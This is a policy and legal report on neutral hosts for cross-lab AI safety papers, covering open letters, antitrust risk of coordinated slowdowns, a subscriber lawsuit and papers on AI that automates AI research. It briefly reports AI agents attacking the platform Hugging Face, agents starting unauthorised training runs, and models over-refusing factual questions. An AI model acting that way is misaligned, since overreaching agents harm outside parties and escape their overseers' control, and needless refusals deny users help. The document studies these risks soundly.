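No host of a cross-lab paper is known to state a threshold and promise to publish nothing below it, but the method is used elsewhere. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, one campaign site for open science lets researchers propose an action and the number of people it needs, and keeps pledges anonymous and inactive until that many have joined. *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* discusses a similar conditional pledge that campaigners against advanced AI have tried for a protest march.

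The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" may have come closest. They had 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day, so they probably gathered many of them privately beforehand. It is not publicly known whether anyone's signature depended on a rival's.

### Does a host make a paper look less self-serving?

Critics often distrust the labs' warnings about AI. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against corporate concentration, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that he thinks many of the labs' safety views are sincere. He added that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic lack strong defences against cheaper rivals, which gives them a commercial interest in strict rules. Warnings that AI is dangerous can also sound like advertising for a powerful product.

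An outside host ought to weaken these suspicions, because it doesn't sell the product, but the results so far are not encouraging. Two nonprofits helped to organise "Pacing the Frontier", yet the signatories still had to defend their motives. Two days after publication, O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that some people are determined to see an attempt at regulatory capture (companies shaping rules in their own favour) or hype. He answered that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew among the signatories was sincere. He did not mention the organisers. Readers who distrust employees of AI companies will probably still distrust them, whoever invited them to sign.

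Labs seem to think that outsiders add credibility, at least for tests of their own systems. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, Altman said that an outside opinion on safety work would become increasingly valuable. But the same companies publish a lot about safety under their own names, so fear of looking self-serving can't be a general obstacle to publishing.

Writing under a third party may matter more for recommendations than for data. Anthropic and OpenAI published their figures on AI R&D automation themselves, but staff of both companies gave their advice to governments in the jointly signed paper by Chan and colleagues. If one company had written those recommendations alone, it would have been asking for rules that also bind its competitors.

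### Work, secrets and standing

Hosts save lab researchers work. For most of the documented papers, people outside the labs largely handled choosing the guests, writing the first draft and dealing with months of comments. The labs could easily afford to pay for this work, and OpenAI organised one of the workshops and co-hosted another. They are more likely to be short of senior researchers' time and the internal approval that an official project with a competitor would need. Commenting on somebody else's draft takes less of both. This explanation is a guess based on how the work was divided, since no participant is known to have given it as a reason.

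There is better evidence that people value confidentiality. Of the 1,134 signatories in akrolsmir's copy of "Pacing the Frontier", 267, or nearly a quarter, signed anonymously, although Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed under their own names. In 2024, six of the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic who signed an open letter on the right to warn about AI risks withheld their names, according to The Hill.

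An anonymous signature is useful only if someone readers trust has checked that the signatory works where they say. An outside body can do this without telling the employer. A lab organising its own letter would find it harder to promise signatories the same confidentiality.

The Chatham House Rule does not release a guest from a confidentiality agreement with their employer, so a careful employee will still keep quiet about unpublished results. The 2024 signatories complained that broad agreements of this kind stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except their own companies.

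Influence is the hardest motive to isolate, because public-spirited and ambitious people would both want their signatures to count. Some signatories openly wanted political attention. Praneet Rathi of Anthropic, for example, wrote that he supported the effort to get the US government to pay more attention to coordination between labs. The organisers evidently considered signatories' standing too. An OpenAI researcher widely known online as "roon" recalled that he had signed with his real name but the organisers preferred to list him as roon.

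A joint paper can also give a lab researcher what an internal memo can't, such as academic credit and policymakers' attention. Writing in a personal capacity makes this easier, since the researcher gets the byline and the employer can disown the argument. "Pacing the Frontier" lists Dawn Song as a vice president at Meta, while the title page of Chan and colleagues' paper lists her only as a Berkeley academic. The two labels carry different kinds of authority, though nobody has explained why they differ.

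### Experts, go-betweens and unofficial diplomats

Political scientists have studied similar arrangements between governments for decades. Peter Haas's *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) describes networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Haas called such a network an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy project. He argued that these networks matter most when governments are uncertain and turn to experts to learn what their own interests are.

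Safety researchers at rival labs fit part of this description. Many have worked together, since staff often move between companies. Jan Leike attended the 2017 Oxford workshop as a DeepMind researcher and signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee. They also share some written norms. One of the principles agreed at a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, as described in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

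Haas's theory fits policy less well. It helps explain why rival researchers understand each other's worries, but it would predict a more definite joint programme than the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" seem to have. They disagreed about whether the current speed is dangerous, how far to trust governments and whether a slowdown would do more harm than good.

David Guston's theory is more about the host. *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001) describes bodies that sit between science and politics. They involve people from both sides together with professional mediators, help them produce things both can use, such as reports and standards, and answer separately to each side. A well-known example is the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have funded jointly since 1980 to study air pollution. Each side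 might have dismissed research that the other had funded alone.

Like a boundary organisation, a convenor of cross-lab papers works between companies, researchers and policymakers, but it is usually accountable to its own trustees and funders. The labs usually have no formal say in who runs it, and governments mostly supervise it only as they would any other charity or university. Guston thought boundary organisations were stable because both sides could hold them to account, so his theory suggests that a convenor without such ties has to rely on its reputation.

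"Track two" diplomacy, in which private citizens from hostile states discuss problems that their governments can't easily raise officially, is the closest of the three to a convened paper. The Pugwash conferences are the classic case. In July 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. They came as individuals, not as government representatives, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting.

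Some of their ideas reached the negotiations. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, which they called "black boxes", to check for secret nuclear tests without admitting foreign inspectors. Governments took up the idea in the test-ban talks but could not agree on inspections. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by not covering underground tests.

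Lab employees in a convened meeting can similarly try out a proposal that their company has not approved, and the company can ignore it. But Pugwash participants mostly aimed to pass ideas privately to officials, whereas a jointly signed paper makes them public immediately. Many lab signatories are also senior executives or co-founders, who can hardly act as unofficially as a visiting physicist could.

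### Short statements and full papers

CAIS's 2023 statement on extinction risk is 22 words. Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, kept it short because experts who agreed about the danger had different views on what to do. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, but none of them had signed an open letter two months earlier that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

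"Pacing the Frontier" is longer, at two short paragraphs and a request. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that careful wording had widened its support. The signatories ask for preparations that would allow a slowdown later and don't call for one now. They write "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and they don't spell out the worst outcomes. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within about a day.

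That is more than a statement of personal views normally gets. One of the organisers, the advocacy group Encode AI, was an unlikely partner for OpenAI because it had publicly opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. The signatories evidently did not need a host that had never quarrelled with their employers. They may have found the text mild enough to sign.

The comments reveal how much disagreement it covered:

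| Signatory | Employer | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Carroll | OpenAI | In the near future we may urgently want an international slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development |
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The current pace is not yet dangerous, but having the option to slow down is important |
| Danny Sawyer | Google | Pacing will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, so plan it before a crisis |
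| John Schulman | Thinking Machines | The labs should start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved |
| Francesca Surraco | Anthropic | Voluntary commitments are not enough, and binding regulation is needed now |
| Joseph Krisciunas | OpenAI | A "conflicted endorsement", wary of regulatory capture and of governments using the technology |
| Lauren Deason | Meta | It needs to be much clearer what the ability to pace development means |

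Carroll and Hadfield could both sign a request for options, though they could not easily have co-written ten pages of recommendations. Signatories could record dissent in personal comments, which is easier than negotiating a disclaimer. But only about 6% of the people on the first day's list wrote one, so nobody knows how the rest interpreted the request.

The number of signatures can also be misleading. The group was large for one drawn from rival companies, but it was still a small minority of the workforce. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, and the Google figure may be too high because at least one of its signatories works in the cloud business. Mowshowitz points out that the share was much higher among the best-known researchers.

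A full paper requires its authors to agree on more, because they have to accept a chain of argument with definitions, evidence and particular recommendations. Each extra claim gives someone a reason to leave. In return, readers learn what the authors want done and can check and criticise the argument. Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and Dawn Song signed both Chan and colleagues' paper and "Pacing the Frontier", which came out about two months earlier.

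Chan and colleagues had quite possibly started the paper before the statement appeared, since joint papers have often taken a year or more. The statement may therefore not have led to the paper, even though it showed each author that the others were willing to talk publicly about slowing down.

People asked to sign a short statement mostly just sign or decline, but the host or lead drafter of a joint paper has to keep listening to objections for months. Co-authors therefore have more need to trust whoever settles their disagreements.

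### Which subjects are easiest to share?

Ben Bucknall and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, asked a related question about countries, mainly the United States and China, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They argue that cooperation on safety research can go wrong if it advances dangerous capabilities, exposes sensitive information or gives a partner an opportunity to do harm. These risks vary by subject, so it makes little sense to be for or against cooperation in general. They found research on verification (ways to check what someone is doing with AI) and shared protocols to be suitable areas.

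Their reasoning carries over to companies fairly well. A company's sensitive information is mostly trade secrets, such as training methods and the weaknesses of unreleased models. A shared procedure for reporting incidents reveals little about how anyone builds a model, and every lab can use it. Verification also appeals to rivals because it reduces their need to trust each other, the same reason the scientists at Pugwash proposed their black boxes.

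Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. The results might help the public, but a detailed method for testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack could teach someone how to make it better at planning one. A lab would also show its rivals exactly where its model is strong or weak.

The cross-lab papers so far mostly follow this pattern. They cover misuse, ways to check developers' claims, measures to prevent misunderstandings, and policy on AI R&D automation, rather than how to train better models. Chan and colleagues, for instance, could rely on published figures without revealing anything new.

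Even a subject that involves no trade secrets can divide the labs if it affects their business models. In July 2026, days before "Pacing the Frontier", other technology companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, which developers release for anyone to download and adapt. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position, as Willison noted. Amodei warned about misuse for cyber and biological attacks and about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States. The labs disagreed about who should have the models, and a better convenor probably could not have resolved that.

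Rival labs can agree more easily on policy about future risks. A recommendation to prepare for an event that may happen in a few years affects every frontier lab in roughly the same way and requires little of them this quarter. This helps explain why rivals can sign papers about an intelligence explosion while competing for customers. It is also a reason not to give their agreement too much weight.

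### Cooperation without a neutral host

Labs can also cooperate directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed to see how the models themselves behaved. They published the results in August. Anthropic reported that some OpenAI models were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, and OpenAI reported that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure.

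No outside body ran the exercise or wrote it up. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The two companies could evidently keep a commercial dispute separate from a safety project without a third party.

But they did not write a joint paper. Each company published its own findings on its own website, so neither had to approve the other's wording. The exercise also involved only two labs that had already agreed on the terms, and in the invented example that is when a host has the least to do. The exercise is good evidence that rivals can share tests without a host, but weaker evidence that a larger group could agree on a shared argument without one.

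The Frontier Model Forum, which its member companies fund and control, brings more labs together. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new capabilities. The Forum publishes guidance in its own name, without needing each researcher to sign. This suits technical good practice, but outsiders might be more sceptical if the Forum recommended how governments should treat its members. Sharing information among competitors also raises antitrust questions, which some people give as a reason to prefer an outside host.

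Sometimes labs set up a third party to share control of something. OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block formed the Agentic AI Foundation to develop standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. They placed it under the Linux Foundation, an established nonprofit that hosts shared software, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Block Form Agentic AI Foundation*. A company that adopts a standard wants to know that a competitor can't change it at will. Co-authors have a similar but milder worry about who controls the final draft.

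#### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also working on a body of their own to set safety standards. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body, either as a partnership between government and industry or as a self-regulator under federal oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed on 15 September that the three companies had been in talks since his proposal. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported later that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies were now going ahead without government oversight.

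The proposed body is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US brokerage firms. The comparison is incomplete because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. Without an official supervisor, the new body would be closer to a trade association with ambitious rules.

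The new body's planned functions include support for outside testing before a model's release, rules for reporting incidents and a system for accrediting auditors. The fullest account is 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some of them. Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, but they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that this would create a barrier for competitors with little say over the rules.

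The three companies seem to have ended up working without a neutral host by default, so their case is weaker evidence than it looks that labs don't need one. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, publicly opposed new regulation. 李 recounts that the White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that industry-led standards would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them.

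In the latest detailed reports, from late September 2026, the companies were still planning the body and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They were considering several well-known people for the top job, including Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. ETV Bharat wrote that the companies had already approached both, while 李 wrote that nobody had formally contacted some of the people on the list. Stan pointed out that The Next Web had not independently verified The Information's report, and that the body's enforcement powers remained undefined.

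## Does a neutral host protect labs from antitrust claims?

A neutral host gives labs little legal protection by itself. Antitrust law covers what rivals agree and what they tell each other, whoever organises the meeting. In September 2026, subscribers to AI services sued four labs over an alleged agreement to slow down. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they argued that the companies had been talking for months, and pointed to July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The plaintiffs cited the statement even though it had outside organisers and people signed it as individuals.

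Most papers organized by a neutral convenor carry little antitrust risk, because the authors publish arguments and advice, and their employers make no promises to each other. The risk grows when companies make commitments or share information they would normally hide from a competitor.

### What the law forbids when rivals meet

In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds per se, without considering any justification, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, treats agreements to limit the development or release of products as limits on output. A plaintiff who wins can recover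 three times the loss, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decline to.

The EU's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers formal agreements and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Its examples of forbidden conduct include limiting technical development, so it applies to pace and quality as well as price. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total for colluding with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. But the Commission accepted other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks that hold the cleaning fluid. By analogy, AI labs would have more trouble defending an agreement not to exceed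 a set level of safety than a shared format for reporting incidents.

Rivals can also break the law without promising each other anything. Dutch mobile phone operators met once, in 2001, and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that a single meeting can be enough for a violation. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official said in March 2026 that, for pricing software, a concerted practice or an exchange of information is sufficient. Madhavi Singh writes in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the US Justice Department has made clear that exchanging information can be a violation even if no price-fixing follows.

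For AI labs, the sensitive information would include launch dates, prices, spending on computing and the abilities of unreleased models. A researcher who tells a workshop that her company won't release its next model until some safety tests are finished may be trying to set a good example, but she is also telling competitors that they have more time.

### Research agendas, common practices and slowdowns

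Publishing a research agenda is the safest thing a convened group might do. A list of unsolved problems leaves each lab free to work on whatever it likes, and anyone can read it. Papers that make recommendations to governments have extra protection in the United States. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, competitors may jointly ask for a law even if it would hurt their rivals. Chan and colleagues' advice to policymakers and "Pacing the Frontier" both look like this kind of request. The subscribers say they don't object to labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But a judge may still admit such a request as evidence of a separate private agreement.

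Doing joint research is somewhat riskier than publishing a list of topics, because the partners could use the project to hold each other back. In 1969 the US government settled a suit accusing carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls, run through their trade association, to delay introducing the controls.

Courts usually apply the rule of reason when labs recommend a common practice, such as a set of tests that every lab should run before a release, because common standards often help customers. The antitrust risk rises if the participants promise to comply, punish companies that don't, or write a standard that smaller competitors can't meet. Singh raises this concern about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to fix security flaws. She thinks the group's best practices could become an unofficial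 industry standard that keeps others out. A host that invites only the largest labs to write a safety standard could face the same criticism, even if it has no commercial interest of its own.

An agreement to slow development is much more dangerous legally. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI have described a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, notifies the other developers, and resumes once it has dealt with the problem. The others pause work on similar models in the meantime. Felstead compares three versions:

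| Version of the pause | How the labs are connected | Felstead's view of the US risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each lab has its own contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's products |
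| Formal agreement | The labs commit to each other | Could be illegal per se |

The difficulty for anyone designing a pause is that commitments, notifications, checks and penalties make it credible and also prove that an agreement exists.

Good intentions may not protect labs either. A US society of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. Labs could also point to *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead quotes for the rule against output limits. The Court applied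 the rule of reason to the college sports association in that case, since sports leagues can't exist without some common rules, but the association still lost.

### When the host carries the agreement

Competitors can conspire without speaking to each other. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, an intermediary (the hub) deals separately with competing firms (the spokes), each of which understands that the others are doing the same. The classic US case is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A Texas cinema company sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to require minimum ticket prices for later runs of their films. There was no direct proof that the distributors had discussed the plan among themselves, but the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each had gone along with it knowing that the others had been asked. The cinema company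 was neutral in the narrow sense that it didn't compete with the distributors.

A host that holds back signatures until it has them all is passing assurances between rival labs, which is part of what makes it useful. This is harmless for a position paper, because the labs are only agreeing to publish an opinion. If they were agreeing to delay their next models, the same private assurances could be evidence of a conspiracy.

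Recent disputes over pricing software have tested how far the idea reaches. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, hotel customers alleged that operators on the Las Vegas Strip kept room rates high by using the same software, a claim that Crowell & Moring's *Antitrust* describes as hub-and-spoke. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit in August 2025. In July 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a similar suit against casino hotels in Atlantic City. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the judges relied on allegations that the hotels had supplied the software with current, non-public data and knew that their competitors did too.

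Mayer Brown thinks both rulings depended on whether the software pooled private information from competitors. Nobody knows whether a court would apply this to a workshop, but it is fairly clear that a participant's private remark about a future model shouldn't reappear in a host's summary sent to rival labs, even without a name attached. The Chatham House Rule doesn't solve this, because the competitors in the room still hear everything. The rule could also make it harder for a lab to prove later that its employee had talked only about safety.

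The US government has paid attention to third parties of this kind. In March 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in a suit by turkey buyers, who allege that producers shared sensitive information through a company that compiles industry data. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) treats the filing as part of a continuing interest in how competitors share information.

A host can be liable too. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines totalling €348,000 on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings and collected data for a cartel of companies making plastics additives. The court rejected its argument that it couldn't restrict competition in a market where it sold nothing. Nonprofits aren't exempt. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which writes safety codes, lost an antitrust case in the US Supreme Court in 1982 after volunteers had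 used its authority to suggest that a boiler part was unsafe. One of them worked for a competitor of the part's manufacturer.

AC-Treuhand knowingly helped a cartel, and the engineers' society lent its name to a damaging claim about one company's product. A university centre that only runs an open discussion of research priorities faces much less legal risk. But it may be less able than a large lab to pay for a lawsuit, so its staff still have reason to be careful.

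### What a host can do

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, limit what they disclose, keep making their own decisions and check whether they are shutting anyone out. For a workshop that leads to a paper, this would mean something like the following:

| Precaution | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A competition lawyer checks the agenda and can interrupt the meeting | Stops a safety discussion from drifting into business plans | Conversations over dinner |
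| Participants don't discuss launch dates, prices, computing budgets or unreleased models | Removes the information most useful to competitors | Some safety questions are hard to discuss without details of new models |
| The host publishes the agenda and the paper | Shows outsiders what the meeting was for | Doesn't show what people said privately |
| People sign as individuals | Supports the argument that their employers made no promise | Weaker for executives who can commit their companies |
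| Recommendations are voluntary, and each lab decides alone whether to follow them | Avoids a commitment between competitors | Labs that privately assure each other they will comply may still have an agreement |

The US statute closest to this work is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress passed the original version in 1984 and later extended it to joint production and standard-setting organisations. The Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason rather than treat them as illegal per se. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of making a written agreement, a plaintiff who wins can generally recover only actual damages, plus interest and costs, instead of triple damages.

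The Act covers joint experiments, testing and the exchange of research results, among other things. It doesn't cover sharing prices, costs or sales figures that the research doesn't require. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that the Act would only partially protect agreements to slow AI development. The Act matters little for an ordinary position paper, because its authors aren't running a joint research venture.

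An organisation that sets voluntary standards through an open and balanced process qualifies for the rule of reason and reduced damages, but the companies taking part do not gain the same protection. A neutral standards host could therefore face less antitrust risk than the labs it invites.

A host that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Singh notes that the department issued several during the COVID-19 pandemic to companies cooperating on medical supplies. A letter doesn't rule out a later case, but it makes one much less likely. In 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 and were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's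 *The Prompt* (2026).

### Amodei's waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for labs to coordinate on slowing down. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated such discussions or at least enabled them, and that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

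It isn't clear how much protection a waiver could give. If officials only promised not to sue, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general still could. To prevent those suits, the labs would need a new statute or an exemption under an existing one.

The companies may also have wanted more than Amodei's wording suggests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes approaches to Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, reported that on 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions. Ferguson compared doing both to digging a moat, a barrier that protects established companies from new competitors.

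Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, often still called xAI) on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with Amodei. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

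The plaintiffs have to show that the public posts were part of an agreement and not just four people expressing similar opinions. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators was specific, but it concerned oversight, which doesn't necessarily slow development. OpenAI had also paused some training after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, before Amodei's essay appeared, and the attack gave it an obvious reason of its own to pause.

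Proving harm could be just as difficult. According to Legal 500, federal judge Rita Lin dismissed a separate case's claims that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers who sued had no evidence that better search options would have been available without the agreements. The AI subscribers may also have to show that they would have had better models without the alleged agreement.

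The case was still at an early stage in mid-November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the suit and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not decide whether the companies broke the law.

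President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Accord includes a clause on regular meetings, but it is voluntary and doesn't exempt its signatories from the Sherman Act. Felstead points out that if Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Companies that meet under a voluntary accord can't use that argument, and neither could members of the standards body that, according to The Information, three labs are planning without government oversight.

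### Is the antitrust risk an excuse?

Legal scholars were discussing this problem well before the lawsuit. In 2021, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge published *AI & Antitrust*, which compared proposals for cooperation between AI developers with competition law, mainly the EU's, and looked for ways to reconcile them. Belfield had taken part in this kind of cooperation himself, as a co-author of the 2018 report on malicious use and the 2020 paper on verifiable claims. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examined the same question under US law for joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources. He argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs even from clearly beneficial cooperation.

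The evidence that antitrust law deters labs from collaborating is rather thin. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, cites OpenAI and Anthropic's decision to leave unreleased models out of their 2025 tests of each other's systems as an example of antitrust uncertainty holding companies back. It takes this example from Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), so the two articles aren't independent evidence. Protecting trade secrets would also have been reason enough to leave those models out. Anthropic has said more directly that clearer rules "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards", but a company that wants looser rules has an interest in saying this.

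Other groups have asked the agencies for clearer protection. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which generally favours less regulation, wants explicit safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asks for more certainty about shared standards and safety testing. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes a similar case for companies trying to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models.

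Antitrust officials from both parties are less convinced. Mondaq quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, as saying existing laws contain no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same period, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who has led the division under Trump, invited labs with concerns to come and see him, and mentioned a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq cautions that the statement doesn't necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer, finds more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

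These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are often about different kinds of cooperation. Kanter is probably right about most workshops and papers, and Felstead has good reason to worry about a binding pause. It is hard to believe that antitrust law prevents labs from discussing safety at all, given how many papers their employees have written together since 2018. There are no reports of an antitrust claim against a host or author over a jointly signed safety paper.

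Labs may still have reason to be cautious about the middle ground, such as sharing test results for unreleased models. An official's encouragement offers limited comfort. In April 2026 the acting head of the antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, was warning AI companies about unlawful information-sharing, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By the autumn Woodward was in charge, and Trump had already nominated Adam Candeub for the job. A business review letter, which a lab or a host could request for a specific project, would be more reliable than Assefi's or Woodward's remarks. No lab or host is publicly known to have requested one for a cross-lab safety paper.

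## Does the host change the conclusions? Three papers on AI that automates AI research

Three groups, each with a different host, published papers on AI R&D automation. Joshua Clymer, Isabella Duan and colleagues wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025) after a workshop of their own. CSET published *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026, and Chan and colleagues published their paper on a possible intelligence explosion on 28 September 2026.

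The three papers cover nearly the same subject, so if hosts shape a paper's conclusions, the effect should show up here. The recommendations do differ a good deal, from four modest safeguards to a speed limit on AI progress. But the papers also differ in date, guests and purpose, so the host is only one possible explanation.

### April 2025: four safeguards for developers

Clymer and colleagues started from a red line that the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had proposed in 2024. Under it, no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Nobody had worked out what meaningful approval would involve. Twenty people spent two days on that question and on how the risks might arise.

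The authors write only that "we facilitated" the workshop. The host was most likely the Safe AI Forum, the nonprofit that runs the International Dialogues, since Duan, Fynn Heide and other co-authors worked there. The Forum doesn't compete with any lab, so it is neutral in that narrow sense, but it was following up a demand from its own meetings. The participants probably never seriously considered whether a red line was a good idea.

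No one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed. The closest to a lab signatory was Chaochao Lu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains large models. Several other authors worked at Chinese universities. Some of the 20 participants came from "industry", which could mean a frontier lab or a company that only uses AI.

The group agreed on two thresholds. As the recommendations are worded, the lower one is the point at which AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, and the higher one is the point at which rapid autonomous improvement becomes possible. The four recommendations all tell developers what to do:

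- Understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does much of that work.
- Detect AI agents inside the company that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
- Quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that come from automated research.
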